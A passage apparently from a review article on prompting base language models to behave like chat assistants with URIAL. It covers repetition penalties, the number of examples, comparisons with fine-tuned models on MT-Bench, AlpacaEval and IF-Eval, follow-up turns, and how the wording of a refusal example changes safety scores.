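Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write JSON for 200 real-world specifications. The share of valid outputs was 97% without a penalty, 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1, and only 23% at 1.3. The 1.1 penalty hurt programming more, reducing the share of HumanEval coding problems solved from 59% to 47%. URIAL's penalty of 1.15 may therefore have lowered its MT-Bench scores, since MT-Bench includes coding questions.

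Repetition penalties can also make ordinary conversation worse. Weidmann and colleagues found that one lowered the MT-Bench score of the fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, which they attribute to the penalty suppressing phrases that need to recur in reasoning steps. They also point out that ordinary penalties penalize line breaks, speaker labels and formatting marks.

For in-context alignment, the markers that end an answer may matter most. URIAL's closing backticks already appear in the prompt, so a repetition penalty that counts the prompt discourages them from the first word of the new answer. The same applies to a query label used as the end marker. A setting meant to prevent endless output could therefore make it harder for the model to stop. None of these studies measured how often this happens. A simple test would be to compare the rate of endless output with and without the penalty, using the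 same URIAL prompt.

Weidmann and colleagues evaluated a more selective penalty, DRY, which penalises a token only when it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. The penalty grows with the length of the match. On three fine-tuned models of 1.5B to 7B, DRY reduced the share of steps that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%, while an ordinary repetition penalty reduced it to 8.3%. DRY left the 70B model's MT-Bench score essentially unchanged.

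However, Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. DRY also missed many loops in structured text. It restarts matching at characters such as line breaks and colons to protect formatting, so it never counts a long match in a loop of short lines.

### Different settings in different studies

Studies of in-context alignment use different settings, even when they test the same prompt.

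| Source | Temperature | Repetition penalty for base models |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 0 | 1.1 |
| AI2's example script for AlpacaEval | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 1.15 |
| Ponce and Etchegoyhen | 0 | 1.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0 | None stated |

Zhao and colleagues took their penalty of 1.15 from the MT-Bench script in AI2's repository, so URIAL's own developers used different values for different tests. Lin and colleagues mention their penalty only in an appendix.

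Lin and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Ponce and Etchegoyhen all applied the penalty to base models but not to their fine-tuned counterparts. This is reasonable because base models are more likely to loop, but it means their comparisons test a prompt plus a penalty against fine-tuning. The penalty could help the base model in conversation while hurting it in code.

Huang and colleagues don't state a repetition penalty for their tests. If they used none, that may partly explain why their MT-Bench scores for Llama 2 are so much lower than AI2's. In the previous section's example, the 70B model repeats its prompt because "Query" is slightly more probable than the best alternative (0.30 against 0.25), a difference of only 0.18 between their logits. A penalty of 1.1 would make the alternative more probable if the logit of "Query" was more than about 2 points from zero and the alternative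 had not already appeared in the prompt.

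## Do more examples make it more reliable?

URIAL's instruction and three examples take up about 1,000 tokens. Many base models released since 2024 accept prompts of 32,000 tokens or more, which leaves room for dozens more examples. Adding a few usually helps, but the gains soon stop, and adding more makes some models worse.

### From one example to eight

Lin and colleagues tested a one-example version of URIAL, which kept only the question about renewable energy, and an eight-example version, which added examples on mathematics, coding, poetry, a practical procedure and safety. The averages below leave out the safety score.

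| Base model | Examples | Helpfulness | Depth | Average of five qualities | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.57 | 155 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3 | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.69 | 171 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.34 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 | 4.08 | 3.68 | 4.25 | 179 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 4.57 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 4.54 | 161 |

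One example is almost enough for the 70B model. Its overall score, with safety included, was 4.62, compared with 4.74 for three examples and 3.33 for the Markdown format alone. (Some of that gain may come from the system prompt, which the one-example version also contains.)

Eight examples made both 7B models slightly less helpful. Llama 2 7B's overall score still rose, from 4.33 to 4.37, but only because its answers to unsafe requests improved. Lin and colleagues recommend three examples as a balance between quality and cost. They didn't try one example on a 7B model or eight on the 70B model, so their results don't show whether larger models need fewer examples.

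### From ten to 250

Zhao and colleagues used many more examples, up to about 50 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 250 for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly as many as fit in each model's context window. They drew the examples at random from SkillMix, the small, high-quality collection, five separate times for each prompt length.

On the first turn of MT-Bench, both models improved as the number of examples rose to about 20. Adding more than 30 had no clear benefit, and Llama's scores declined slightly after 100. Second-turn scores fell as the prompt grew and ended up below those of the base model with no prompt, probably because all the examples were single-turn, as with URIAL.

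AlpacaEval 2.0 is entirely single-turn and has ten times as many requests as MT-Bench. The table gives the average win rate over three runs and the standard deviation between runs.

| Random examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 ± 0.0 | 2.99 ± 0.0 |
| 1 | 11.98 ± 0.7 | 8.66 ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 12.50 ± 1.3 | 11.56 ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 14.86 ± 0.4 | 15.11 ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 13.20 ± 0.7 | 15.18 ± 0.8 |
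| 30 | 12.45 ± 0.1 | 13.90 ± 0.2 |
| 50 | 13.80 ± 0.7 | 15.49 ± 0.8 |

For Mistral, the first example gives about three-quarters of the gain from ten. For Llama, it gives a little under half, and the result depends much more on which example is drawn. Beyond ten examples, neither model shows a steady trend.

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a base model can infer the style of a good answer from the prompt, but that further examples then add little. This would explain why chat differs from tasks such as classification and translation, where earlier studies found clear benefits from long prompts.

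Even in those tasks, adding examples eventually stops helping. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains in translation into less common languages flattened after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, although the models could accept a million. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that the scores of Google's Gemini assistants on algebra problems leveled off at about ten examples and mostly declined past 50.

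### Choosing examples by search

Random draws leave open whether a few well-chosen examples could do better than many ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a greedy search, which picks the best next example at each step without reconsidering earlier choices:

1. Draw 100 candidates at random from SkillMix.
2. Add each one in turn to URIAL as a fourth example, which gives 100 different prompts.
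3. Run all 100 prompts on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and keep the one with the best first-turn score.
4. Discard the candidates that scored below a threshold, then repeat the process for a fifth and a sixth example.

The final scores come from GPT-4, the usual MT-Bench judge.

| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval (%) | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
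| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| URIAL and one chosen example | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 |
| URIAL and two | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 |
| URIAL and three | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 |

One chosen example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. For both Llama and Mistral, one chosen example matched the best score reached with any number of random examples. The fifth and sixth examples added only 0.20 points for Llama and nothing for Mistral.

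The search may fit the prompt to the benchmark, since the highest of 100 scores is partly due to luck. If all 100 prompts were equally good and chance moved their scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best would still score about 0.5 points above the average, which is close to the gains in the table. But most candidates improved on URIAL when added as a fourth example, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

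Changing the judge only partly solves this problem. It guards against a prompt that happens to suit GPT-4 Turbo's scoring biases, but both judges score answers to the same 80 conversations, and with greedy decoding those answers should be nearly the same. A prompt that did well because it suited those particular questions would keep its advantage.

AlpacaEval is a better check because the search never used it. There, one chosen example helped Llama but lowered Mistral's win rate from 8.22% to 7.53%. Three random SkillMix examples, without URIAL's own, reached 12.50% on Mistral and 11.56% on Llama, well above every prompt that the search found. (GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and is also the opponent in AlpacaEval, so those examples may simply teach a base model to sound like its opponent.)

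The chosen examples don't reliably carry over to other models either. Zhao and colleagues ran a second search on Mistral, this time in the lower-quality Evol-Instruct collection, and gave the resulting prompts to Mixtral 8x22B. Mixtral's first-turn score was 8.28 with URIAL, then 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 as they added the three examples one by one. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B started at 5.19, then scored 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10. Anyone who uses this kind of search should repeat it for each model and keep a separate set of questions for the final test.

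### Small models and short context windows

Ponce and Etchegoyhen extended URIAL to 6, 12 and 24 examples, using GPT-4 to write the new ones. In English, their two medium-sized models did best with 12. The gap between Llama 3.1 8B and its fine-tuned counterpart shrank from 0.76 to 0.48 points, and EuroLLM 9B scored 0.06 points higher than its counterpart.

The small models did best with six examples. The table shows how far each one trailed its fine-tuned counterpart on the average of the five qualities.

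| Base model | 3 examples | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.84 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Collapse |

The two failures at 24 examples probably have different causes. Llama 3.2 1B can take in 128,000 tokens at once (its context window). The prompt easily fits, so the model seems to make poor use of the long prompt. EuroLLM 1.7B has a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which must hold the prompt, the question and the answer.

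Lin and colleagues' token counts give an idea of the sizes involved. The lengths of their one-, three- and eight-example prompts work out at 203 to 234 tokens per added example. A prompt with *k* examples therefore needs roughly

1,011 + *c* × (*k* − 3) tokens, with *c* between 203 and 234.

| Examples | Estimated prompt length | Room left in a 4,096-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,011 | 3,085 |
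| 6 | 1,620–1,713 | 2,383–2,476 |
| 12 | 2,838–3,117 | 979–1,258 |
| 24 | 5,274–5,925 | None (1,178–1,829 tokens too long) |

Ponce and Etchegoyhen's extra examples may be shorter than Lin and colleagues', and EuroLLM divides text into tokens differently. But for all 24 examples to fit in its context window, the 21 new ones would have to average under 147 tokens each, and even then there would be no room for a question. The Spanish results also suggest that the window is the problem, since 24 examples ruined EuroLLM 9B's answers, while Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly worse with 24 than with three.

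When a prompt is too long for the context window, the trouble starts before the first word of the answer. By contrast, when software cuts an output at an end marker or at Ponce and Etchegoyhen's limit of 2,048 tokens, the model has already read the whole prompt, and the part of the answer before the cut may be fine. If the prompt is too long, some software drops the beginning, which contains the instruction, and other software drops the end, which contains the user's question. If the software drops nothing, the model has to handle positions beyond any it saw in training and often produces nonsense. Ponce and Etchegoyhen name the short window as the likely cause of the collapse but don't say which of these happened.

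Han avoided the problem by limiting the examples and the answer to about 4,000 tokens together, just under Llama 2's window of 4,096.

The most useful measure of reliability would be how often answers are unusable at each prompt length. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted URIAL's endless outputs only for the three-example prompt. Using six examples raised Llama 3.2 1B's average score, but nobody has shown that it made the model stop more often.

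### When examples lower the score

The sharpest drop in a base model's accuracy came on an air traffic control task. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller, and *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models sort these readbacks, in Chinese, into five categories such as correct, incorrect and incomplete. The Qwen3 14B base model got 75.71% right with no examples, but only about 43 to 46% with one to four examples per category (5 to 20 in all). Its fine-tuned counterpart improved from 86.69% to 91.05%.

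The base model would have scored higher by answering "correct" every time, since 48% of the test readbacks were correct. But the 75.71% starting point is also misleading, because every prompt included the prediction of a separately trained classifier that was right 87.02% of the time. A model could do well without examples by mostly copying that prediction, and much of the base model's drop may have come from the examples drawing it away from the prediction. Deng and colleagues conclude that the task needs a fine-tuned model, although the fine-tuned Phi-4 14B's score also fell, from 85.00% to 70.96%, with one example per category.

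The same Qwen3 base model benefits from examples on a different task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested the 4B, 8B and 14B versions on a puzzle in which the model must infer a grid's layout from random walks through it, then name the point two steps to the right. All three improved on every type of grid when given examples, up to 32, though the gains gradually shrank. The researchers scored the most probable of the possible answers, so badly formatted output could not count as an error, which may partly explain the different result. Examples can still hurt base models on other tasks too, as they did the Qwen2.5-Math models.

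Most other reports of harm concern fine-tuned models, which are already trained to answer requests. When Zhao and colleagues gave URIAL to the fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.2, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. The same prompt raised the base model's first-turn score. *FewMMBench* (2026) found a similar contrast in models that take both images and text as input. Examples improved some base models by more than ten points but made little difference to fine-tuned ones.

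The size of the harm varies greatly, even for one model. On a classification task in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released only in fine-tuned form, scored 0.907 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with no examples, 0.635 with two and about 0.78 with five to eight. The paper suggests that two examples prompted longer answers in which the right label was harder to find, while more examples partly restored the short format. On Ukrainian news, however, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) found that examples lowered the same model's accuracy only from 58.3% to 55.9%, a difference of five articles out of 204. The average gain across the ten models with usable results was 24 points.

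Ovcharov also tested whether the content of the examples lowered accuracy, or just the longer prompt. Blocking the model's attention to the examples, while leaving them in the prompt, raised accuracy to 59.3%. This suggests that their content was the cause, but the gain was only seven correct answers, and the model was compressed to 4 bits.

Adding examples doesn't reliably make models answer in the requested format either. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, asked 20 fine-tuned models, from 0.5B to 72B, to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of the right option. Three examples raised the average share of valid labels from 64.72% to 71.16%, but the change was not statistically significant. With lettered options, the share rose from 15.00% to 79.10% for an 8B Llama model but fell from 84.73% to 74.37% for a 7B Qwen model. Among the Qwen models, the 1.5B, 3B,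 32B and 72B benefited from the examples, while the 0.5B, 7B and 14B did not.

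## When does a prompted base model match its fine-tuned counterpart?

The original URIAL tests are the best evidence that a prompt can replace fine-tuning. On just-eval-instruct, two of the three base models that Lin and colleagues tested scored higher with URIAL than their official fine-tuned versions. Each cell below gives the URIAL score, then the fine-tuned model's score.

| Model | All six qualities | Safety | Other five |
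|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 4.29 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 4.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 / 4.44 | 4.92 / 4.75 | 4.58 / 4.38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 4.96 / 5.00 | 4.69 / 4.60 |

The prompted Llama 2 7B base model trails its fine-tuned counterpart almost entirely because of safety, and is only 0.02 points behind on the other five qualities. The prompted Mistral base model has the clearest win, but its fine-tuned counterpart was fairly weak. Mistral fine-tuned that model only on sample answers, whereas Meta also trained Llama 2 Chat on people's preferences.

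Huang and colleagues found the same split by size. With all three parts of the prompt in place, the 70B model always beat Llama 2 Chat, which scored at most 4.73 at any size. At 7B and 13B, every full prompt lost to the chat model of the same size, and the 7B chat model without a system prompt beat every prompted 13B configuration. Safety doesn't explain the loss at 7B this time, because the base model scored 4.97 for safety with the default URIAL prompt. On the other five qualities it averaged 4.04, while Llama 2 Chat never averaged less than 4.21 at any size. (In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's tests, the gap was wider still for the newer and much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.)

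### How much work goes into the prompt

The two wins in the first table are small enough for a change of judge to reverse them. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran URIAL with a newer and stricter version of GPT-4 as the judge. On the five qualities other than safety, Mistral 7B scored 3.56 with URIAL and 3.66 with fine-tuning, while Llama 2 70B scored 3.97 with URIAL and 4.07 with fine-tuning. Both prompted models still did better on factuality and engagement. The prompted 70B model's deficit comes almost entirely from depth, where it scored 3.08 and the fine-tuned model scored 3.56.

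Singla and colleagues then replaced URIAL with a prompt that language models write and improve themselves:

1. The search starts from sample questions with plain answers. For each question, an evaluator model picks the criteria that matter, such as admitting the limits of its knowledge when the question is about recent news.
2. The evaluator scores the answer on those criteria and explains its faults. Another model rewrites the answer, and the search keeps the best versions.
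3. The same procedure improves the system prompt, this time separately for each base model.

With the finished prompt, which contains two examples, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B outperformed their fine-tuned counterparts. However, the fine-tuned models had only a basic prompt in that comparison, and they also improve with an optimised one.

| Model | Base, optimised prompt | Fine-tuned, basic prompt | Fine-tuned, optimised prompt |
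|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

When both models get an optimised prompt, the base model ties with its fine-tuned counterpart for Mistral, but trails it by 0.13 points for Llama 2 70B and by 0.52 for the newer Llama 3 8B.

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) also improved on URIAL in *RIDE* by choosing examples more systematically. They measured each example's "value impact", the average change in a model's score when that example precedes the question. GPT-4o then rewrote the best examples in particular styles. For examples with factual content, the original versions raised scores by an average of 0.18 points over the six qualities, while longer versions with a human tone and a clear introduction, body and summary raised them by 1.02. The final set of three examples beat the best earlier method by up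 to 0.22 points on just-eval-instruct, more than the gap between URIAL and fine-tuning in any row of the first table. With margins this small, whether the prompted or the fine-tuned model scores higher on this test depends largely on how much effort someone has put into the prompt.

### Imitating the fine-tuned model

Two answers can get the same score but have little in common. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) asked whether a base model can produce the same answers as its fine-tuned counterpart. They tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 434 questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA dataset.

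They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems, so that "drink" and "drinking" count as one. The similarity of two answers with stem sets *A* and *B* is

|*A* ∩ *B*| ÷ |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. Llama 2 Chat words its answers differently each time, so even two of its own answers to the same question have an average similarity of only 0.34 on the LIMA questions and 0.36 on the disputed ones. With the best prompt, the base model's answers reached 0.33 and 0.31.

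This is close, but for every question the prompt included GPT-4's summary of Llama 2 Chat's answer, so the base model had an outline of the content and only had to write it up. The base model's figures also seem to come from the closest of five attempts, while the chat model's are averages over all pairs of answers. Lake and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds nothing that a prompt can't recover from the base model. Their results support this for style and level of detail, but are weaker evidence that the base model would have chosen the same content unaided.

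Without the summaries, Llama 2 7B with the ordinary URIAL prompt scored well below Llama 2 Chat. On the LIMA questions, it scored 4.34 for helpfulness against the chat model's 4.94, and 3.46 for depth against 4.72. The gap in depth was about as large on the disputed questions. The chat model's answers were about twice as long, and Lake and colleagues found that a single answer often covers points that the base model makes only across several attempts.

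The prompted model was also less consistent than the chat model. At a temperature of 0.5, its answers to the same LIMA question had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with 0.34 for the chat model and 0.11 for the base model without URIAL.

### Wider gaps on newer models

Prompted base models do much worse against their fine-tuned counterparts on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to their official fine-tuned versions, and the fine-tuned version had the higher average score every time. A negative lead in the table means the prompted model scored higher.

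| Model | Average with URIAL | Average, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned lead, first turn | Fine-tuned lead, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.83 | 6.53 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 | 1.07 | 1.66 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (4-bit) | 7.71 | 8.52 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 | 7.86 | 1.45 | 2.77 |
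| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 | 1.32 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

The two models that come close, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, are the same two that beat their counterparts in Lin and colleagues' tests. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL's examples suit the models Lin and colleagues had available when they wrote the prompt.

At 70B, the gap between the prompted base model and its fine-tuned counterpart grew from 0.09 points for Llama 2 to 2.34 for Llama 3. About two-thirds of that growth comes from better fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned average rose by 1.54 points while the prompted average fell by 0.71. The prompted model's score fell only on the second turn. On the first turn it rose slightly, while the fine-tuned score rose from 7.37 to 8.96.

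The results differ for other pairs of models. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the first-turn score rose by 1.09 points with URIAL and by 1.15 with fine-tuning, so the gap hardly changed. From Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2, the score fell by 0.50 points with URIAL and rose by 0.75 with fine-tuning. Better fine-tuning is the larger factor in all three cases, but not the only one.

The scores by category show what the newer fine-tuning added. They cover both turns, and each cell gives the URIAL score first.

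| Category | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.15 / 3.75 | 4.35 / 7.85 |
| Mathematics | 3.60 / 4.10 | 3.80 / 7.35 |
| Reasoning | 6.10 / 5.95 | 4.95 / 6.25 |
| Extracting information | 7.70 / 7.40 | 6.20 / 9.75 |
| Humanities | 9.75 / 9.85 | 8.00 / 10.00 |
| Role-play | 7.33 / 7.90 | 7.25 / 9.30 |
| Science and engineering | 8.75 / 9.13 | 8.55 / 9.60 |
| Writing | 9.50 / 9.50 | 8.10 / 9.80 |

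The prompted Llama 2 70B matched Llama 2 Chat in coding mainly because the chat model was bad at it. In the next generation, the fine-tuned score rose by 4.10 points and the prompted score by 0.20. Mathematics followed the same pattern. Lin and colleagues had themselves warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only to base models, which probably exaggerates the coding gap somewhat. Each category also has only ten conversations.

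Llama 3 may be an unusually poor candidate for prompting. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compared sample outputs from Qwen3 and Llama 3 base models. The Qwen3 models broke a task into ordered steps and kept to a role, while the Llama 3 models often repeated general definitions or echoed the prompt. This comparison uses a handful of examples instead of scores, so it doesn't show how close a prompted Qwen3 would come to its fine-tuned version. None of the comparisons in this section includes a fine-tuned model trained to reason at length before answering, as many newer assistants are. The gap in mathematics and coding would probably be larger with such a model.

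### Facts, tools and precise instructions

Prompting works better on some tasks than on others. Huang and colleagues compared five versions of Llama 2 on three tests. They fine-tuned two of the versions themselves, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on Alpaca, a set of 56,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote. Each cell in the table gives the scores at 7B, 13B and 70B.

| Version of Llama 2 | Natural Questions, short facts (%) | T-Eval, tool use (0–100) | IF-Eval, precise instructions (%) |
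|---|---|---|---|
| Base, request alone | 30.7 / 36.3 / 42.2 | Not tested | 26.5 / 30.0 / 30.9 |
| Base with URIAL | 27.5 / 30.2 / 34.3 | 28.0 / 45.5 / 46.9 | 20.6 / 25.0 / 31.1 |
| Trained on LIMA | 18.2 / 22.7 / 34.0 | 8.6 / 11.8 / 17.6 | 21.3 / 25.4 / 31.0 |
| Trained on Alpaca | 20.3 / 22.0 / 32.0 | 21.6 / 27.9 / 42.6 | 27.4 / 35.6 / 43.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 18.6 / 21.8 / 29.4 | 31.1 / 39.8 / 41.3 | 41.5 / 44.3 / 45.5 |

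On short factual questions, URIAL beats every fine-tuned version at every size, although its lead over the LIMA model at 70B is tiny. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that prompting preserves more of the base model's knowledge than fine-tuning does. That claim is hard to judge because only the first sentence of each answer is scored. Adding Meta's system prompt to the 70B chat model lowered its score from 29.4% to 18.0%. A system prompt can't erase knowledge from a model's weights, so much of the chat models' deficit probably comes from how they open their answers.

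Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can damage recall. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered Meta, while the fine-tuned version answered that the name had not changed. They also cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning a 13B Llama model on machine-written instructions lowered its MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a long greeting can't explain the drop. But the result depends on the training data, and better data might have prevented it.

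On tool use, the prompted model trails Llama 2 Chat by 3.1 points at 7B, then leads by 5.7 at 13B and 5.6 at 70B. With the alternative prompts that did best on just-eval-instruct, the lead disappears at 13B and widens to 16.6 points at 70B.

The overall score also doesn't show that each model was consistently better at different parts of the task. At all three sizes, URIAL did better at choosing a suitable tool and understanding how to use it, while Llama 2 Chat did better at planning a series of steps and reviewing the result. At 70B, the prompted model scored 68.0 for choosing tools, compared with the chat model's 39.5, but 41.0 for planning, compared with 55.8. Huang and colleagues used only 100 samples, and their results give no evidence that the prompted model's advantage would hold against a newer assistant trained specifically to use tools.

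Prompting does worst on IF-Eval, which tests whether models follow rules such as minimum lengths and required keywords. The fine-tuned 7B model scores 41.5%, 10.4 points more than the prompted 70B model. At 7B and 13B, URIAL does worse than giving the model the request alone.

One possible reason is that URIAL's examples all begin with a greeting and end with a closing remark, which would break a rule about how an answer has to start or finish. The test's strict scoring judges the answer as written, while its loose scoring also accepts an answer that follows the rules once its first line, last line or some formatting is removed. If greetings and closing remarks were the main problem, URIAL would gain more from loose scoring than the bare request does. At 13B, switching from strict to loose scoring raised the share of requests with every rule satisfied from 17.6% to 21.4% with URIAL, but from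 19.0% to 28.3% without it, so the cause must lie mostly elsewhere. The examples may teach the model to answer everything in one style, since none of them includes a rule to follow. The bare model's score may also be slightly inflated, because rambling text can meet a minimum length by accident.

On IF-Eval, prompting the base model with three examples and fine-tuning it on LIMA's 1,000 examples give scores within 0.7 points of each other at every size. The Alpaca model scores much higher, especially at 70B. On this test, the amount and kind of data seem to matter more than whether the examples go into the prompt or the weights.

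### Follow-up questions

When a conversation continues, the software adds the first question and the model's answer to the end of the prompt, then adds the follow-up in the same layout. The first exchange now looks like a fourth example. The three original examples are unrelated to one another, so the pattern suggests that each new query starts afresh, but a follow-up such as "make it shorter" depends on the previous answer. If that answer was poor, it also becomes an example of how to respond.

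Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding more of URIAL's single-turn examples lowered Mistral 7B v0.2's second-turn score, although it raised the first-turn score. The researchers then tested examples that included a follow-up question and answer written by GPT-4o. The table gives second-turn scores on MT-Bench.

| Version | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, request alone | 5.68 | 5.17 |
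| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with a second turn in each example | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three labelled two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Fine-tuned counterpart | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closes 58% of the gap between URIAL and fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral. Most of Llama's gain comes from adding a second turn to URIAL's own examples, but for Mistral this only brings the score back to its level with no prompt. First-turn scores also rise, from 6.95 to 7.22 for Llama and from 6.99 to 7.20 for Mistral.

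Zhao and colleagues ran this test only on these two models, so it is unclear how much two-turn examples would help Llama 3 70B or GPT-4-Base, where the second-turn gap is widest. MT-Bench also stops at two turns. A longer conversation would contain more of the model's own answers, which could reinforce the pattern or let mistakes build up.

Fine-tuning doesn't automatically solve the problem. In Huang and colleagues' MT-Bench results for the 70B models, the second turn was harder for every version.

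| Version of Llama 2 70B | First turn | Second turn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 6.65 | 5.98 | 0.67 |
| Base with URIAL | 6.34 | 4.34 | 2.00 |
| Trained on LIMA | 5.85 | 3.50 | 2.35 |
| Trained on Alpaca | 6.64 | 3.03 | 3.61 |

The Alpaca model almost equaled Llama 2 Chat on the first turn but scored about half as much on the second. Prompting with URIAL handled follow-ups better than simple fine-tuning on either LIMA or Alpaca. At 7B and 13B, none of the three versions could really hold a conversation, with second-turn scores all between 2.3 and 2.8.

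### Prompting and training on the same examples

An official assistant was trained on far more data than a short prompt contains, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues controlled for this by using the same examples for both methods. They drew random sets of 3 to 250 examples from SkillMix, the collection of high-quality single-turn answers, and either placed them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. They also fine-tuned on larger sets, up to all 4,000 examples, which would not fit in a prompt. For small sets, they trained for six passes over the examples.

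On first turns, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well for Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. With more examples, only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best score that prompting reached with 20 or 30. Someone with only a few dozen good examples therefore loses little on single questions by prompting instead of fine-tuning, and may get better results.

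It is surprising that fine-tuning works with only three examples, since a model could memorise them. It may work partly because these models already score above 6 on the first turn with greedy decoding and no examples, so both methods build on some existing ability.

Fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on second turns for both models. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the score, while adding training data raised it. With enough data, the fine-tuned Mistral came close to its official counterpart, even though none of the SkillMix examples has a second turn.

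This conflicts with the results for Huang and colleagues' Alpaca model, which also learned from single-turn answers but did very badly on follow-ups. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Huang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model, and they limited the Alpaca training texts to 512 tokens, which is shorter than many two-turn conversations. Their Alpaca answers may also be less varied than SkillMix's. Nobody has tested which of these differences is responsible.

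The lower-quality Evol-Instruct examples hurt both prompting and fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, performance dropped less on Llama than on Mistral, so a stronger base model may partly make up for weaker training data.

Zhao and colleagues also measured, on 25 sample answers, how far each method shifted next-token probabilities from those of the plain Mistral base model. With URIAL, the difference was large for the first few tokens and then fell to almost nothing. After fine-tuning, it lasted through the whole answer, even with only three training examples, and it grew with more data. This may be why fine-tuning carries over better to follow-up questions. The prompt mostly affects how an answer begins, and a follow-up requires the model to keep using the earlier conversation after that point. The measurement used single-turn answers, though, so it doesn't test this directly.

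## Are refusals and other languages as reliable as ordinary English answers?

Only one of URIAL's three original examples shows a refusal, in response to a question about torturing a friend. How a prompted model handles dangerous requests may therefore depend on a few sentences of text.

### The wording of a single refusal

Replacing URIAL's sample answers with GPT-4's made the smaller Llama 2 models much less safe, and Huang and colleagues looked for the cause in the reply to the torture question. URIAL's reply expresses sympathy, followed by an explicit refusal to help. GPT-4's reply also expresses sympathy, but it has no refusal, only an explanation of why revenge is a bad idea and a suggestion to talk calmly with the friend.

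To test whether this mattered, they inserted URIAL's refusal sentence into GPT-4's reply and reran the 100 unsafe requests. Each cell gives the average safety score, then the number of answers that scored only 1 or 2.

| Sample answers | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's | 4.97 / 1 | 4.95 / 1 | 5.00 / 0 |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 / 38 | 3.84 / 31 | 4.92 / 2 |
| GPT-4's with the refusing sentence | 3.88 / 28 | 4.36 / 16 | 4.93 / 2 |

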